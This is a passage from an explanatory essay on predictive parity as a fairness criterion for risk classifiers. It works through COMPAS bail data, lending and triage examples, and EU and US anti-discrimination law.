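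The most extreme rule, which Benger and Ligett describe, ignores individual scores. It gives the positive label to everyone in the group with the higher base rate and the negative label to everyone in the other. This technically satisfies sufficiency, because no label goes to members of both groups, but the selection rates of 100 per cent and zero show that the rule selects by group alone.

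## Deciding whether predictive parity is the right requirement

A lender can equalise its PPVs between groups with a lottery, so predictive parity doesn't prove that a classifier is fair. Whether to require it depends mainly on who uses the label and who suffers when the label is wrong. The case for requiring it is strongest when someone must act on a label and knows little else about the person.

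### Why a label should mean the same for everyone

If a label is less reliable for one group, anyone who knows this has a reason to take the group into account. A judge who knows that a high COMPAS score is correct less often for women than for men must either accept the higher error rate for women or interpret the same score differently for each sex. The judge would not face this choice if the PPVs and NPVs were equal for both sexes.

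Decision-makers also need a standard that fits what they know. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson objects that equalising error rates means comparing people by their outcomes, which nobody knows when the decision is made. To equalise error rates, a court might have to label white defendants high-risk if their chance of rearrest is at least 15 per cent, but Black defendants only if it is at least 25 per cent. A defendant with a 20 per cent chance would then be labelled high-risk if white but not if Black. Mayson calls the idea behind this "deeply incoherent".

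That argument goes too far. Auditors do know the outcomes afterwards, and people reasonably judge courts by how often they convict the innocent, although no jury knows for certain who is innocent. The argument also counts against predictive parity, because equalising PPVs can require different thresholds too. Mayson accepts this and asks for predictive parity only as far as it is compatible with giving people with the same risk the same score.

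Like equalised odds but unlike equal selection rates, predictive parity also never penalises a perfect predictor.

*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* connects predictive parity and equal error rates to individual welfare by giving conditions under which they are equivalent to "prejudice freeness" and "envy freeness", respectively. But it shows that statistical criteria are generally disconnected from welfare, so equal PPVs alone don't guarantee that a classifier treats anyone well.

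### Objections and replies

Predictive parity permits large gaps in error rates and usually makes some gap unavoidable when base rates differ. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, but about 0.8 among white defendants.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2020 law review article, argues that PPV is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness concerns what the judge does. On this view, equal PPVs are a poor measure of fairness. A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is more informative, but only as a warning that the data may be biased or that the program may be compounding an earlier injustice. The article separates belief from action too sharply, since a judge who overestimates women's risk will probably also treat women too harshly. But it is right that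 a correct belief about risk doesn't determine how the judge should act.

Mayson replies that equalising error rates may not help the group it is supposed to protect, because equal rates don't mean equal numbers of errors. Suppose a program misses half the reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 51 per cent of the first group and 39 per cent of the second reoffend. It misses 255 people in the first group and 195 in the second. If victims tend to come from the same community as offenders, the first community suffers more of the crimes that the program failed to predict. Mayson also cites an estimate by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, in Broward County, equalising false positive rates without detaining more people would have increased violent crime by 7 per cent, and that 17 per cent of those detained would have been low-risk. These are good reasons to weigh the consequences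 before equalising error rates, but they don't justify leaving error rates out of an audit.

Another objection is that predictive parity takes base rates as given, even if they result from past injustice. If decades of discrimination have left one group poorer, more of its members may default on loans. A program that predicts defaults accurately can have equal PPVs while refusing loans to that group more often, which may keep the group poor.

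Mayson agrees with much of this diagnosis but argues that the problem is prediction itself. Any forecast based on the past will reproduce its inequalities, whether a program or a judge makes it, so replacing the program with a judge's intuition only makes the inequality harder to see. Mayson's remedy depends on the source of the difference. If the records are distorted, as when arrests don't reflect offending, officials should stop predicting that outcome. Otherwise, they should keep the prediction accurate but change their response, offering support to high-risk people by default instead of restraining them.

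Some evidence suggests that this can work. A federal court program in Pennsylvania helps people leaving prison with housing, jobs, education and driving licences, and admits only those with a medium-to-high risk of violent reoffending. Over eleven years, 15 per cent of its participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8 per cent of similar people outside the program. Some of the difference may reflect who joined, and Mayson discloses having volunteered there, so isn't a disinterested observer. Mayson also describes a less encouraging policing strategy called focused deterrence. Police are supposed to offer high-risk people help as well as threaten them with punishment, but in practice the help tends to disappear. Until institutions change how they respond to risk, accurate predictions will still lead to heavier burdens on the group with the higher base rate.

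Predictive parity also reveals little about people who never receive the favourable label. A lender's PPV covers only the applicants it approved. Requiring equal NPVs as well would take account of the applicants it refused, and reporting selection rates would show what share of each group was refused. Neither addition covers people who never applied, perhaps because the lender advertised only in richer districts.

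Kasy (2024) argues more broadly, in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and treat bias as a departure from profit maximisation. Kasy would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. This criticism fits lending well, because a lender has its own reasons to care whether approved borrowers repay. It fits less well where a label imposes a burden, because people wrongly given the label also have an interest in a high PPV.

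### From unequal errors to unequal penalties

Chouldechova used a simple model to show how unequal error rates affect defendants. Every high-risk defendant receives a long penalty and every low-risk defendant a short one. (The paper's printed definition swaps the two, but its proof and results fit this version.) If a share h of a group has the high-risk label, the group's average penalty is:

average = short + (long − short) × h

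Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the expected gap:

gap = (long − short) × (h in group A − h in group B)

Among people who don't reoffend, h is the false positive rate, and among people who do, it is the true positive rate. In both cases, the gap in penalties depends on a gap in error rates, and the PPV doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose that high-risk defendants spend a year in jail and low-risk defendants go free. ProPublica's counts then give these averages, in days:

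| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 164 | 86 | 78 |
| Reoffended | 263 | 191 | 72 |
| Everyone | 215 | 127 | 88 |

Black defendants who didn't reoffend would spend nearly twice as long in jail as white defendants who didn't, and only 27 days less than white defendants who did. Yet the PPVs would be nearly equal, so the court would appear to be jailing both groups on similar evidence.

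Chouldechova also derived an upper limit for the gap, which depends on the non-overlap between the groups' score distributions. The non-overlap is 24.5 per cent for Black and white defendants' COMPAS scores, so no cut-off could produce a gap of more than about 89 days across everyone in the example. ProPublica's cut-off produces a gap within two days of that limit. Researchers found a non-overlap of 13.5 per cent for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a tool that US federal courts use, so its limit would be about 49 days.

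To simulate realistic penalties, Chouldechova applied Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward County defendants. The data lacked the detail needed to score criminal records under Pennsylvania's rules, so she gave everyone the same record score. She compared two policies. One gave the maximum sentence for the charge to anyone with a COMPAS score above 4 and the minimum to everyone else. The other raised the sentence in equal steps from the minimum at a score of 1 to the maximum at 10.

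Under both policies, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who didn't. The differences were statistically significant at every level of seriousness except the highest, where there were few defendants. The gap therefore doesn't depend on using a single cut-off. Long criminal records don't fully explain it either, because false positive rates also differed between Black and white defendants with few prior offences. But these sentences are hypothetical, and real judges consider more than a score.

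The conclusion changes if a high-risk label brings help. Chouldechova excludes such uses from the model, giving the example of the PCRA, which is intended to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. If the year in jail were a year of job training and housing support, then under the same formula, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would get 78 more days of support on average than their white counterparts. The main concern would then be people who needed help and didn't get it, who would include 48 per cent of white reoffenders and 28 per cent of Black reoffenders. Most real programs combine help with punishment. The Pennsylvania court program, for instance, also imposes sanctions on participants who break its conditions.

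### Bail, lending and triage compared

The choice of measures should follow from who bears each kind of mistake.

| Use | If the label is too favourable | If the label is too harsh | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Someone may become a victim of crime | A defendant may go to jail needlessly | PPV, NPV and both error rates |
| Lending | The lender loses money and the borrower may be left in debt | A creditworthy applicant goes without a loan | PPV and approval rates, with estimated error rates |
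| Medical triage | A patient waits too long | Other patients wait while staff treat a less urgent case | PPV and error rates for every level |

A judge deciding bail needs the PPV and NPV. But defendants can't refuse the assessment, and those who wouldn't reoffend have a strong interest in a low false positive rate. If the label can lead to detention, that rate deserves the most attention. Officials should also publish how they weigh false positives against false negatives. In Philadelphia, Mayson reports, officials judged that missing a new domestic violence arrest was ten times as bad as wrongly predicting one, and the designers built the program accordingly. Even exactly equal PPVs wouldn't justify jailing people based on COMPAS's higher-risk label, which was wrong for about four in ten people of each race.

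In lending, error rates alone can be misleading. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review.

| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 2,000 | 200 |
| Preselected, would repay | 600 | 60 |
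| Preselected, would not repay | 1,200 | 540 |
| True positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| PPV | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The program meets equalised odds and selects 30 per cent of each group, but it does no better than a lottery because it selects the same proportion of people who will repay as of people who won't. This shows in the PPVs, which equal the base rates. A lender should therefore report PPVs, which it can calculate from its own loans. Applicants also need to know the true positive rate. The lender can only estimate that rate, so it should publish a range for it alongside its approval rates.

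Triage needs measures of both separation and sufficiency for every level. Grazioso and colleagues note that both are usually relevant, and that equal selection rates are a poor goal in medicine because an illness may be more common in one group. A nurse who sees "emergency" or "routine" needs to know how often that label is right, which PPV measures. Patients with emergencies also need the program to recognise them, which good PPVs don't guarantee.

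Suppose a hospital assesses 1,000 patients in each of two groups. Group A has 100 emergencies and group B has 50. In group A, the program labels 100 patients as emergencies, 80 of them correctly. In group B, it labels 25, 20 of them correctly. The PPV is 0.80 in both groups. If the routine and urgent levels are combined into one lower label, that label is right for 98 per cent of the patients who get it in group A and 97 per cent in group B. The program catches 80 per cent of the emergencies in group A and only 40 per cent in group B, a difference that these nearly equal figures do not show. For ordered levels, the hospital should also report how many patients in each group received a label that was too low, and by how many levels.

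All of these figures also depend on measuring the right outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes a US health program, applied to roughly 200 million people a year, that used predicted spending to decide who should get extra care. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they faced more barriers to care, not because they were healthier. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients chosen for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised their share to 46.5 per cent. Equal PPVs for spending wouldn't have revealed the problem, so a hospital should check its labels against clinical need.

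### EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but doesn't tell them which measure to use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) says providers must establish practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty is in Article 10 of the Act, which covers the data used to build and test a system. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes the article's wording, which gives special attention to cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". In bail decisions, for example, detaining someone affects the records that later programs learn from. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the choice of measure remains with providers, standards bodies and those who interpret discrimination law.

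These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the new regulation postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses.

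Under existing discrimination law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Grazioso and colleagues explain that a statistical disparity can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the organisation that made the decision. A gap in PPVs might therefore be evidence, but a court would still have to decide whether it amounted to a disadvantage and whether the organisation could justify it.

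The European Union has extended the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. It now covers organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that supply them, and other AI systems too, but only where strictly necessary. This makes it easier to calculate PPVs by ethnic group, but it doesn't give a lender general permission to set a different threshold for each group. Treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of ethnicity is direct discrimination, which EU law allows only under express exceptions.

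### US law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait) from disparate impact (harming one group more through a neutral rule). Disparate impact can be illegal without any intent to discriminate. Courts and agencies usually look for it by comparing selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. Equal PPVs might help an employer show that a test works for every group, but they wouldn't rebut evidence that the employer selected one group far less often.

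In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact liability and to start removing it from their regulations. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overturn a court ruling. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still bans unjustified disparate impact in employment, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue under both laws, but they can expect less help from the federal government. The Constitution offers less protection in cases such as bail, because a government policy violates the Equal Protection Clause only if it has a discriminatory purpose.

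Group-specific thresholds can also conflict with the ban on disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. A public body that set thresholds by race would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

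*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* argues that the law still leaves more room to use race in algorithms than many designers assume. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. A program given each defendant's race could use housing only for white defendants, which would improve accuracy without setting a different threshold for either group. The article argues that using race this way isn't always disparate treatment. Courts may be less receptive to that argument since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

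An organisation that finds a gap in PPVs can also replace the program with a better one that applies the same rule to everyone. Nachbar (2022) argues that rejecting an old algorithm and adopting a new one are separate decisions with different legal requirements, which gives firms and agencies more flexibility. The executive order reduces federal pressure to fix such gaps, but it leaves the ban on disparate treatment in place, so it does not make group-specific thresholds legally safer.
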